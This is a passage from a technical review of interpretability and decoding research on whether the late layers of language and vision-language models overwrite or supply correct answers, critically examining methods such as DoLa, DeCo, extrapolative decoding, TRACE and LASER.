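*Revealing Perception and Generation Dynamics in LVLMs* (Lyu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) shows several clear cases of overwriting. In one, LLaVA-1.5 is describing a black apple, and the top word in the early readout is "black" from about layer 17 until the last two layers, where "red" replaces it. In four other cases, the final layer changes "away" to "towards", "behind" to "ahead", "sur" (the start of another word) to "sitting", and words for walking to "standing".

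These five examples are hand-picked, and there is no count of how often such changes happen. Lyu and colleagues also point out that late changes are common in correct outputs, and they call sudden late changes an inherent property of these models. In one of their examples, the last layer changes "side" to "brick", which is right and more precise. The examples show that a correct word can lose its place at the very end of the network, but they don't show that a late change is more likely to be harmful than helpful.

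To separate the two, they passed each layer's attention and MLP outputs separately through the output head. In the five bad cases, the wrong word was never the top token in either output at any layer. It repeatedly ranked second to fifth, and these small contributions added up until it overtook the correct word.

Their method, validated dominance correction, checks whether a generated token was ever the top token of any attention or MLP output. If it wasn't, the method replaces it with the token that was most often on top across the layers. The method doesn't subtract earlier layers' scores as DoLa does or add them as DeCo does, but it favors earlier layers over the final one.

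It lowered the share of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions with an invented object from 55.1% to 33.6%, while the share of real objects mentioned barely changed (70.6% to 69.9%). On the newer LLaVA-NeXT, 20.8% of descriptions had an invented object, compared with 28.8% for DoLa. On POPE's yes-or-no questions, it raised F1 by only 0.2 to 0.9 points over the ordinary version of each model.

The large gain on descriptions is weaker evidence for late overwriting than it seems, because the ordinary version draws its tokens at random from the final layer's probabilities. An unlikely token drawn by chance will rarely have ranked first in any layer, so the method will often replace it. In those cases the method is undoing the random draw, and the late layers may already have ranked the right word first. A comparison with greedy decoding under the same settings would show how much of the gain this explains.

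Using only the top tokens of whole-layer readouts as replacements lowered the figure from 55.1% to 46.3%, less than half of the full improvement. The rest depended on tokens from the separate attention and MLP outputs, which aren't what the model would have predicted if it had stopped early. If the right answer had been present in earlier layers and then lost, the whole-layer tokens should have been enough to fix the errors.

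### Extrapolation subtracts earlier layers twice

Some methods look at how predictions change across several layers, and their descriptions don't always make it obvious whether they add or subtract. The equations settle it for extrapolative decoding, from Das, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy Guided Extrapolative Decoding to Improve Factuality in Large Language Models*. They suspect that even the final layer may not have finished improving its prediction, so they estimate what a few more layers would have produced. The score is

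$$F(x) = \ln \hat q_N(x) - \ln q_M(x)$$

where $\hat q_N$ is the extrapolated version of the final prediction. The comparison layer has a minus sign, exactly as in DoLa.

The extrapolation subtracts earlier layers too. For each leading token whose probability rises or falls steadily over the last ten layers, the method fits a straight line and reads it off about five layers past the end. If it fits a separate line for each token, the result is a weighted sum of the probabilities at layers $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_n$, with weights

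$$w_i = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(t-\bar\ell)(\ell_i-\bar\ell)}{\sum_j(\ell_j-\bar\ell)^2}$$

Here $\bar\ell$ is the average layer number and $t$ is the layer at which the method evaluates the fitted line. For LLaMA-33B, the line is fitted to layers 51 to 60 and $t$ is 65. The weights rise from −0.42 at layer 51 to +0.62 at layer 60, and the first four are negative. If a correct answer was losing probability over these layers, the method would lower its probability further, so it depends on late changes being improvements.

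The table gives DoLa's score first and extrapolative decoding's second.

| Model | TruthfulQA MC1 | TruthfulQA MC3 | True and informative | FACTOR (Wikipedia) | StrategyQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 32.2 → 36.1 | 32.1 → 37.0 | 40.8 → 42.2 | 62.2 → 63.1 | 64.1 → 64.8 | 10.5 → 11.0 |
| LLaMA-13B | 28.9 → 32.1 | 34.8 → 37.9 | 44.6 → 47.0 | 66.2 → 66.7 | 67.6 → 68.6 | 18.0 → 19.3 |
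| LLaMA-33B | 30.5 → 29.9 | 34.0 → 35.2 | 49.1 → 50.3 | 70.3 → 70.8 | 72.1 → 74.3 | 35.5 → 38.4 |
| LLaMA-65B | 31.1 → 32.4 | 34.3 → 34.6 | 49.2 → 51.4 | 72.4 → 72.7 | 72.9 → 73.2 | 54.0 → 54.6 |

Das and colleagues describe these gains as large margins over the previous best. That's fair for TruthfulQA on the two smaller models, but not for FACTOR, where the gains are under one point.

The tests on LLaMA-7B are more informative about late layers than the totals are. Extrapolation without any comparison layer raised MC1 from 25.6 to 26.8 and MC3 from 19.2 to 23.5. These gains come only from trends near the top of the network, so they support the late-addition claim, though the MC1 gain amounts to only about ten questions. Applying the extrapolation to every leading token, including those without a steady trend, lowered the full method's MC1 from 36.1 to 30.5. Using the word embedding as the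 comparison layer still gave an MC1 of 31.3, so over half of the full method's gain doesn't require a comparison layer that has processed the question.

According to a footnote in the same work, stopping LLaMA-7B at layer 28 gave an MC1 of 21.3, compared with 25.6 at the final layer. The last four layers therefore produced a net gain of about 35 correct answers on these questions. Layer 28 is also within the range where DeCo finds true objects in images, and LLaVA-1.5's language model is descended from LLaMA.

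*DeLTa* (He, Takase and colleagues, 2025) also fits a line to each token's logits across the layers. It reports gains over its baseline of up to 4.9% on TruthfulQA, 8.1% on StrategyQA and 7.3% on GSM8K. If the method evaluates its line at the last layer or beyond, the same algebra applies and the earliest layers in the fit get negative weights. Ranade, whose own method is discussed below, reports that in the same tests DoLa lowered Mistral-7B's combined score for truth and informativeness from 53.8 to 42.9.

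It is harder to tell whether SLED (Self-Logits Evolution Decoding), which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds or subtracts earlier layers. *Decoding Uncertainty* (2025), a comparison of decoding methods, describes it as contrasting the final logits with those of earlier layers, then using the result to guide a small gradient-like update of the final logits. The word "contrasting" suggests subtraction, as in DoLa, but the description fits both an update that pushes the logits further in the direction they were already moving and one that pulls them back towards the earlier layers.

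*Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation* (2025), which reproduces SLED with help from its original team, also includes an example in which SLED does no better than DoLa. Both methods gave the wrong answer to a question about whether the comedian Josh Blue could compete in the Paralympics. SLED correctly stated that the games are for athletes with disabilities but still concluded that he couldn't compete.

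### Choosing the sign for each question

If some errors need addition and others need subtraction, a method that could tell them apart should beat both. Ranade (2026), in *TRACE*, tries to do this. With $b$ for the final layer's scores for the candidate answers and $t$ for scores that blend in several earlier layers, one part of the method uses

$$u = (1-\lambda)\,b + \lambda\, t$$

When $\lambda$ is +1, the blend replaces the final scores, so earlier layers count positively. When $\lambda$ is −1, the result is $2b - t$, so earlier layers count negatively. The method changes the scores only when the blend separates the top two answers more clearly than the final layer does. $\lambda$ is then positive if the blend scores the final layer's top answer higher than the final layer does, and negative otherwise.

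TRACE raised MC1 in all 45 combinations of 15 models and three benchmarks, by 12.3 points on average. The main results are only limited evidence that both kinds of error are common, because each combination's total includes both the questions where the method added earlier layers and those where it subtracted them. Much of the gain may not come from adding or subtracting. When the answers' scores vary across layers in more than one way, which is possible only with three or more answers, the method can instead take the ranking from the layer with the clearest winner.

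For six of the models, including all three first-generation LLaMAs, the method never chooses between adding and subtracting an earlier layer. If the final layer gives no answer a high probability, the method uses the ranking from the word embedding instead. This can't recover a fact that later layers lost, yet these models' MC1 scores on TruthfulQA rose by 5 to 13 points.

Some of the largest gains also look like corrections of a bias in the scoring. On a set of 500 summaries, Gemma-3-1B went from 30.2% to 77.4%. If each item pairs an accurate summary with a false one, 30.2% is far below the 50% expected from guessing, and reversing every original choice would score 69.8%.

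Ranade's examples show that an early lead for the true answer can be misleading evidence that later layers overwrote it. In one, Qwen3-14B ranks the true answer above a false one, "21 years old", from layer 0 to layer 39, then reverses the order at the final layer. But the true answer was already ahead at layer 0, before the model had processed the question, so at least part of its lead came from its wording.

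In another example, the question is whether a gin and tonic and a Paloma are both based on tequila. Ranade counts "yes" as the truthful answer and "not both drinks" as the final layer's mistake. A gin and tonic is based on gin, so for the question as worded, the late layers replaced a wrong answer with the right one.

### Why both signs can help

Adding an earlier layer and subtracting it can each improve the same model on the same questions, because they correct different errors. In the earlier example of a hundred imaginary questions, subtraction gained six correct answers, and an addition strong enough to make the model always choose the earlier layer's answer would gain ten.

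Whether it helps more to add or subtract an earlier layer probably depends on the kind of task as well. On TruthfulQA, LLaMA-7B's readout was worse at layer 28 than at the final layer, while on images, the best layers to add for LLaVA-1.5 were 20 to 28. For TruthfulQA, Das and colleagues subtract the most confident layer in the upper half of LLaMA-7B, whereas DeCo adds a confident layer from much the same region. A wrong answer about an image contradicts something in the input, which the model may already represent by layer 20. A question about the first Nigerian to win a Nobel Prize comes with no such evidence, so the model has to retrieve the answer from its weights.

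The type of task can't be the whole explanation, though, because DoLa also helps on some of the image tests. It cut the share of InstructBLIP's descriptions that contained an invented object by ten points and raised all four models' scores on POPE. MiniGPT-4's POPE score probably rose because DoLa changed how often the model answers "yes". Half of POPE's questions have "yes" as the right answer, so a model that always answered "yes" would get an F1 of 66.7, and MiniGPT-4 started at 58.5. Either adding or subtracting earlier layers could raise that score a lot just by making "yes" more likely, without making the model better at identifying what is in the picture.

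The two lines of evidence for late overwriting also seem to conflict about what late layers do. When GPT-J was given false demonstrations, its late attention heads copied labels from the prompt, overriding the model's prior. In DeCo's account, late layers instead cause the model's prior to override the input.

One way to reconcile them is that late layers may favour *text* in the context. A description that already mentions a road and a traffic light makes "car" a likely next object, whether or not the picture has one. If the test without an image kept the description written so far, the 91% overlap would partly reflect the influence of that text, and not only general knowledge. Researchers could check this by replacing the earlier sentences with an unrelated true description of the same image. If the invented object then stopped overtaking the real one in the late layers, that would mean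 the original text had caused it to do so.

The comparison of DoLa with DeCo tests both subtracting and adding earlier layers on the same models and images, but the two methods also differ in layer, weight and amount of tuning. An experiment could isolate the effect of the sign by fixing one layer of LLaVA-1.5, such as layer 24, and varying its weight from −1 to +1 under greedy decoding, first on questions about images and then on factual questions without images. Counting how many answers each weight corrects and how many it makes wrong would show whether overwriting or incomplete correction is more common in each task.

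## Interventions on the late layers themselves

Halawi and colleagues disabled five attention heads in GPT-J and measured the effect on its answers. An intervention like this is better evidence about cause than a comparison of readouts. If "Paris" has a probability of 0.40 at layer 20 and 0.10 at the final layer, the readouts don't show which component lowered it, and the 0.40 may only mean that the output head fits layer 20 badly. An intervention needs no early readout, because the researcher alters one component and looks at the model's actual output.

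Interventions can still mislead, because later components receive a different input after the change and may compensate for the loss. A component that matters can then look unimportant. Researchers call this self-repair. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers from GPT-2 and Pythia models or swapped neighbouring ones. The altered models kept 72 to 95% of the original prediction accuracy. Deleting the first layer ruined the predictions, but deleting any one middle layer seemed to make little difference. The middle layers can't all be useless, so the other layers must be able to compensate when one is missing.

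The other risk is putting the model in an unnatural state, as when Halawi and colleagues set attention heads to zero. To reduce this risk, a researcher can replace a component's output with its average output, as they suggest, or with its output on a second, ordinary prompt.

### Late components that supply the answer

The final state is a sum of every component's output, so the final margin is approximately a sum too. With $c_i$ for the output of component $i$ (an attention head or an MLP), $u_c$ and $u_w$ for the output head's vectors for the correct and wrong answers, and $s$ for the scale that normalisation divides by,

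$$m_N \approx \frac{1}{s}\sum_i c_i\cdot(u_c-u_w)$$

Each term is one component's direct contribution, leaving out its effect on later components.

In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) split up the logits of Pythia-2.8b, a 32-layer model, in this way, using about a hundred prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". Four kinds of component raise the score of "Italy". Most can't produce the right answer alone, but together they give it the highest score.

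| Component | Layers | What it promotes | Share of the answer's logit | Probability of the right country without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 16–22 | facts about the Colosseum, such as "Italy" and "Rome" | 18% | 17% |
| Relation heads | 13–18 | countries in general | 24% | 2% |
| Mixed heads | 17–26 | both | 27% | 9% |
| MLPs | all layers together | countries in general | 30% | 21% |

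The layers are those of the individual heads that Chughtai and colleagues name, and the shares omit several components that lower the answer's logit. For the last column, they cut each group's direct link to the output head. Later layers still received the group's output, so they had no change to compensate for. The percentages in that column are geometric means converted from the published losses on the country prompts. With no links cut, the percentage is 60%.

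Subject heads attend to the subject's name and promote facts about it, regardless of the question. One in layer 22 promotes "basketball" for Michael Jordan even when the question is about his country. Relation heads attend to the words "country of" and promote "Italy", "Spain" and "France" alike. One mixed head in layer 23 does both for the Colosseum, adding 0.96 to the logit of "Italy" by attending to the name and 0.30 by attending to the question.

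This is good evidence that components in the upper half of the network supply correct answers. But relation heads and MLPs raise the scores of all countries, so they help "Italy" beat "Rome" but do little to help it beat "Spain". Only the subject and mixed heads clearly separate the right country from the wrong ones, and even they may not store the fact. According to earlier work that Chughtai and colleagues cite, early MLPs attach known facts to the word "Colosseum" before the model has read the question. The later heads then raise the right answer's margin, as the late-addition claim says, but they do so more by moving the relevant facts to the position where the model will answer than by storing them.

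Chughtai and colleagues also kept only prompts for which the correct answer was among the model's top ten predictions, and it usually ranked first. Their results therefore can't show whether late heads help or hurt when the model is wrong.

Fact recall at these depths doesn't easily explain one of DoLa's best results. For LLaMA-7B, which also has 32 layers, the best fixed comparison layer on TruthfulQA was layer 30, but none of the heads that Chughtai and colleagues name comes after layer 26. If LLaMA-7B recalls facts at similar depths, subtracting layer 30 removes most of the contribution of recall, and the gain must come from something else in the last two layers.

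Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, describe a more specific role for MLPs. On prompts such as "As we all know, the capital of France is", they found that attention heads in layer 9 of GPT-2 small move "France" to the final position, and the MLP in layer 10 then shifts the state from "France" towards "Paris". In Llama-2-7B, they attribute this shift to the MLPs in layers 19 and 22.

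Part of their evidence is weaker than it looks. They took the part of the MLP's output that doesn't depend on the layer's other inputs and projected it onto the plane containing the vectors for "France" and "Paris". The result had a cosine similarity of 0.946 with the direction from one to the other, where 1 is perfect alignment. But because a plane has only two dimensions, a random vector projected onto it would score at least that high about one time in ten. The rise in the readout for "Paris" across the same MLP is more convincing.

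### A final layer that lowers correct answers

In GPT-2 small, whose layers are numbered 0 to 11, the capital becomes more probable than the country at layer 10, but both lose most of their probability in the last layer. The correct capital's final probability averages only 5.53% across 15 countries and 15 wordings of the question. The model tends to give a higher probability to a safe continuation such as "not", as in "the capital of France is not".

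Lv and colleagues trace the drop to two steps. Most attention heads in the last layer attend to the first token of the prompt, which researchers usually take as a sign that a head is idle. Some of these heads nevertheless copy common tokens such as "and" and "a" into the state, which dilutes the answer. The final MLP then pushes the state further towards common words. To find this push, they fitted the MLP's output $m$ as a weighted sum of the layer's input $r$ and its heads' outputs $a_h$, plus a constant:

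$$m \approx b + w_r r + \sum_h w_h a_h$$

The intercept $b$ is the same for every prompt in the task. In GPT-2 small, it points in nearly the same direction as the average of the output head's token vectors, weighted by how often each token occurs in the training text (cosine similarity 0.933). A similarity this high is unlikely to arise by chance because it is computed over all of the state's dimensions.

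Lv and colleagues then tried to remove each cause. Masking attention so that the last layer's heads could attend only to the final position raised the correct capital's probability from 5.53% to 15.51%. Subtracting the intercept as well raised it to 25.93%. Similar changes worked on a second task, naming a product's developer, and in larger models. They call the effect a "universal" guard against overconfidence, because confident wrong predictions greatly increase a model's training loss.

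Lv and colleagues call their explanation of the final MLP anecdotal, because they tested the link to word frequency only in GPT-2 models and did not have the training text of the others. "Universal" is therefore too strong a word for the explanation. In Llama-2-7B, the last layer's attention heads help the correct answer, and only the MLP suppresses it.

These experiments support the late-overwriting claim only in a limited sense. The intercept is the same for France and Japan, so it can't contain a wrong fact about either. If it lowers "Paris" and "Rome" equally, the margin between them doesn't change, and "Paris" becomes less likely only relative to words like "not". Lv and colleagues also report the capital's average probability, not how often it ranks first, so it isn't clear how many answers the two remedies corrected.

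Suppression in late layers can also favor the correct answer. In GPT-2 small, two attention heads in layers 10 and 11 mainly lower the score of the country's name, which is a wrong answer to the question.

The chat version of Llama-2-7B gives the correct capital an average probability of 76.60%, compared with 29.11% for the base model. Lv and colleagues suggest that post-training may weaken the final layer's suppression. They don't test this, and the difference could also come from earlier layers or from the late growth in margins that Huang and colleagues found in post-trained models.

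### Removing small components of late weight matrices

The largest accuracy gain from altering late layers comes from Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*. Their method, LASER (layer-selective rank reduction), permanently simplifies one of a model's weight matrices. Singular value decomposition rewrites a matrix as a sum of simple parts, ordered from largest to smallest:

$$W = \sum_i d_i\, u_i v_i^\top, \qquad d_1 \ge d_2 \ge \dots$$

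LASER keeps the first few parts and deletes the rest, often over 90% of them.

Sharma and colleagues tested GPT-J on CounterFact, a set of questions about facts from Wikipedia, such as a person's mother tongue. Simplifying a matrix in a single layer raised accuracy from 13.3% to 24.1%. Simplifying an early layer's MLP made predictions worse, but from around layer 20 it made them better, especially for the first of the MLP's two matrices. Simplifying attention matrices had little effect. Sharma and colleagues chose the best result from a search over many matrices and degrees of simplification, so the 24.1% may overstate the gain, but the trend across layers doesn't depend on that choice.

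The method's project page, *LASER*, reports gains of 20 to 30 percentage points at times on other tasks.

Most of the newly correct answers concern facts that appear rarely in the training data. Before the change, GPT-J mostly answered these questions with words such as "the" or "of". Sharma and colleagues then kept only the parts of the matrix they had previously deleted. With those parts alone, the model produced either common words or a wrong answer of the right type, such as the wrong language.

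If the original answer was "the", GPT-J may have been starting a longer phrase, in which case the gain comes partly from making it name something at once. A deleted part that favours the wrong language is closer to overwriting, because it supports a competing answer of the same type as the correct one. The published description doesn't give the proportion of each, but it reports that the original responses were mainly common words.

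LASER also shows why removing whole components can hide their effects. When Halawi and colleagues zeroed all of GPT-J's late MLPs, its classification accuracy barely changed. If the large parts of a matrix help and the small parts hurt, removing both could give that result, though the two studies used different tasks.

The improvement came with a rise in GPT-J's perplexity on its training text, from 4.8 to 5.0. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so the parts that LASER deletes help slightly with ordinary prediction, where common words are often right.

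### Late layers and confidence

Late layers may also change how certain a prediction is without changing which answer ranks first. Lad and colleagues propose that transformers work in four overlapping stages. The first layers combine tokens into words and names, and the next build up features of the text without making much progress towards a prediction. In the second half, many neurons raise or lower the scores of possible next tokens. Finally, the last layer or so "sharpens" the prediction by removing features no longer needed.

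The evidence for the last stage is suggestive. Near the end of the network, more neurons lower tokens' scores than raise them, and MLP outputs are largest in the final layers of all 11 models measured. In Pythia models, swapping the last two layers spreads the probability over a huge number of tokens, as deleting the first layer does. In GPT-2 models, the same swap leaves predictions mostly unchanged. The experiments compare the altered model with the original on ordinary text, so none of this tests factual accuracy.

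*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) describes a similar sequence called "guess-then-refine". Early layers rank frequent tokens first, and later layers replace them with tokens that fit the context. Models settle function words early and use later layers to recall facts. The early guesses may not be part of the model's own reasoning, because a tuned lens trained to match the final output would also predict frequent words whenever a hidden state contains little other information.

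The most detailed interventions on confidence come from *Wired for Overconfidence* by Zhao, He and colleagues (2026). They had Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answer factual questions and then rate their confidence from 0 to 99. When an answer was wrong, they replaced it with the correct one and asked for the rating again. Using a real answer kept the second prompt natural. To find the source of inflated ratings, they used cases in which the model rated the correct answer much lower than its own wrong one.

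Zhao and colleagues measured the average logit of high ratings (70 to 99) minus that of low ratings (0 to 30). In Qwen, which has 36 layers, the components that most influenced this gap were mainly MLPs in layers 24 to 35. In Llama, which has 28 layers, they were two attention heads in layers 13 and 14 and MLPs in layers 14 to 27. They then replaced each component's output with its output on the prompt containing the correct answer. For Qwen on PopQA, replacing the top ten components together lowered the gap by 8.5, while the reductions from replacing them one at a time add up to about 20.3. The sum is larger because each component affects later ones in the list, so the separate figures count some of the same effect more than once.

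Partly cancelling the components' influence brought stated confidence much closer to accuracy. The average mismatch fell from 0.49 to 0.11 for Qwen and from 0.57 to 0.06 for Llama. Replacing the components' outputs with fixed averages lowered Llama's mismatch further, to 0.02, but that isn't clearly better, because a model that gave every answer the same rating, equal to its overall accuracy, would have a mismatch of zero without being able to tell right answers from wrong ones. The fixed averages did worse on the Brier score, which also rewards telling right from wrong (0.161 against 0.146, where lower is better).

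Zhao and colleagues found that the late-layer components behind a model's stated confidence respond to its answer largely regardless of whether the answer is correct. The components involved in retrieving facts extend further back, into the early and middle layers. Late layers can therefore raise confidence without adding a fact. However, this result concerns confidence ratings that the model states in words, and the probability it gives to an answer may depend on other components.

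### What layer contrast does to each effect

If normalisation used the same scale at every layer, subtracting the comparison margin would cancel the contributions of all earlier components. It would leave the sum of the late ones, helpful and harmful alike:

$$m_N-m_M \approx \frac{1}{s}\sum_{i\,>\,M} c_i\cdot(u_c-u_w)$$

Layer contrast therefore gives more weight to components that supply the right answer after the comparison layer, but also to late components that promote a wrong answer, such as the head that promotes "basketball" as Michael Jordan's country.

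Changes in confidence behave differently. Suppose the late layers only multiply every logit by a number $k$, so that $m_N = k\,m_M$. The contrast margin is then

$$m_N-m_M=\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)m_N$$

If $k$ is above 1, the late layers sharpen the prediction and the contrast margin keeps the same sign, so no answer changes. If $k$ is below 1, the late layers flatten the prediction and the sign reverses. A right and a wrong answer that both pass the plausibility threshold then swap their final-layer order, whichever was ahead.

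The margins in this table are invented.

| Effect of the late layers | Comparison margin | Final margin | Contrast margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply the right answer | −2.0 | −0.5 | +1.5 | repair |
| Suppress the right answer | +1.0 | −0.5 | −1.5 | still wrong |
| Sharpen an error | −0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | still wrong |
| Flatten an error | −1.0 | −0.5 | +0.5 | repair |
| Flatten a correct answer | +1.0 | +0.5 | −0.5 | breakage |

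Late layers can correct wrong answers without adding any information about the question. For example, on a two-option test where the model usually picks the wrong option, reversing its choices would raise accuracy.

Flattening could easily happen because normalisation divides the state by its size. If late layers write something large that is unrelated to either answer, the division shrinks the margin between them. The common tokens that Lv and colleagues found in GPT-2's last layer would shrink the margin between two capitals in this way. However, Huang and colleagues measured a sharp late rise in margins, which is sharpening. Layer contrast should have little effect in that case, whether the answer is right or wrong.

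When late layers suppress the correct answer in favour of common words, the effect of contrastive decoding is harder to predict because it depends on the comparison layer. Suppose the final layer gives "not" a probability of 0.20 and "Paris" 0.10. If a late comparison layer gives "not" 0.10 and "Paris" 0.30, subtracting its log-probabilities puts "Paris" further behind. But if an early comparison layer gives "not" 0.05 and "Paris" 0.001, "Paris" scores higher, because its probability grew a hundredfold and that of "not" only fourfold. Early readouts that favour frequent words would often produce the second case. Subtracting them would then remove that preference, which ignores context, and the score would improve even though the last layer had lowered the correct answer's probability.

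Multiple-choice tests would mostly miss this kind of suppression, since "not" isn't one of the options. The suppression matters more when the model writes its own answer.

A net gain in accuracy could therefore come from facts supplied by the late layers, from flattened margins, or from a weakened preference for common words. Counting repairs (wrong answers made right) and breakages (right answers made wrong) separately would help distinguish these explanations. If late layers supply facts, they should raise the right answer's margin on questions the model already gets right, so breakages should be rare. Flattening breaks correct answers as readily as it repairs wrong ones. When Huang and colleagues subtracted layer 20 of Mistral-7B, breakages were nearly as common as repairs, so the result is weak evidence that the late layers were supplying facts. But they tested only answers the model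 had given with high confidence.

Combining the two kinds of experiment would be a more direct test. In Pythia-2.8b, one could cut the direct links from the subject and mixed heads above the comparison layer and then run DoLa. Most of its gain over ordinary decoding should disappear if the gain came from the facts those heads supply, but remain if it came from flattening or from common words.
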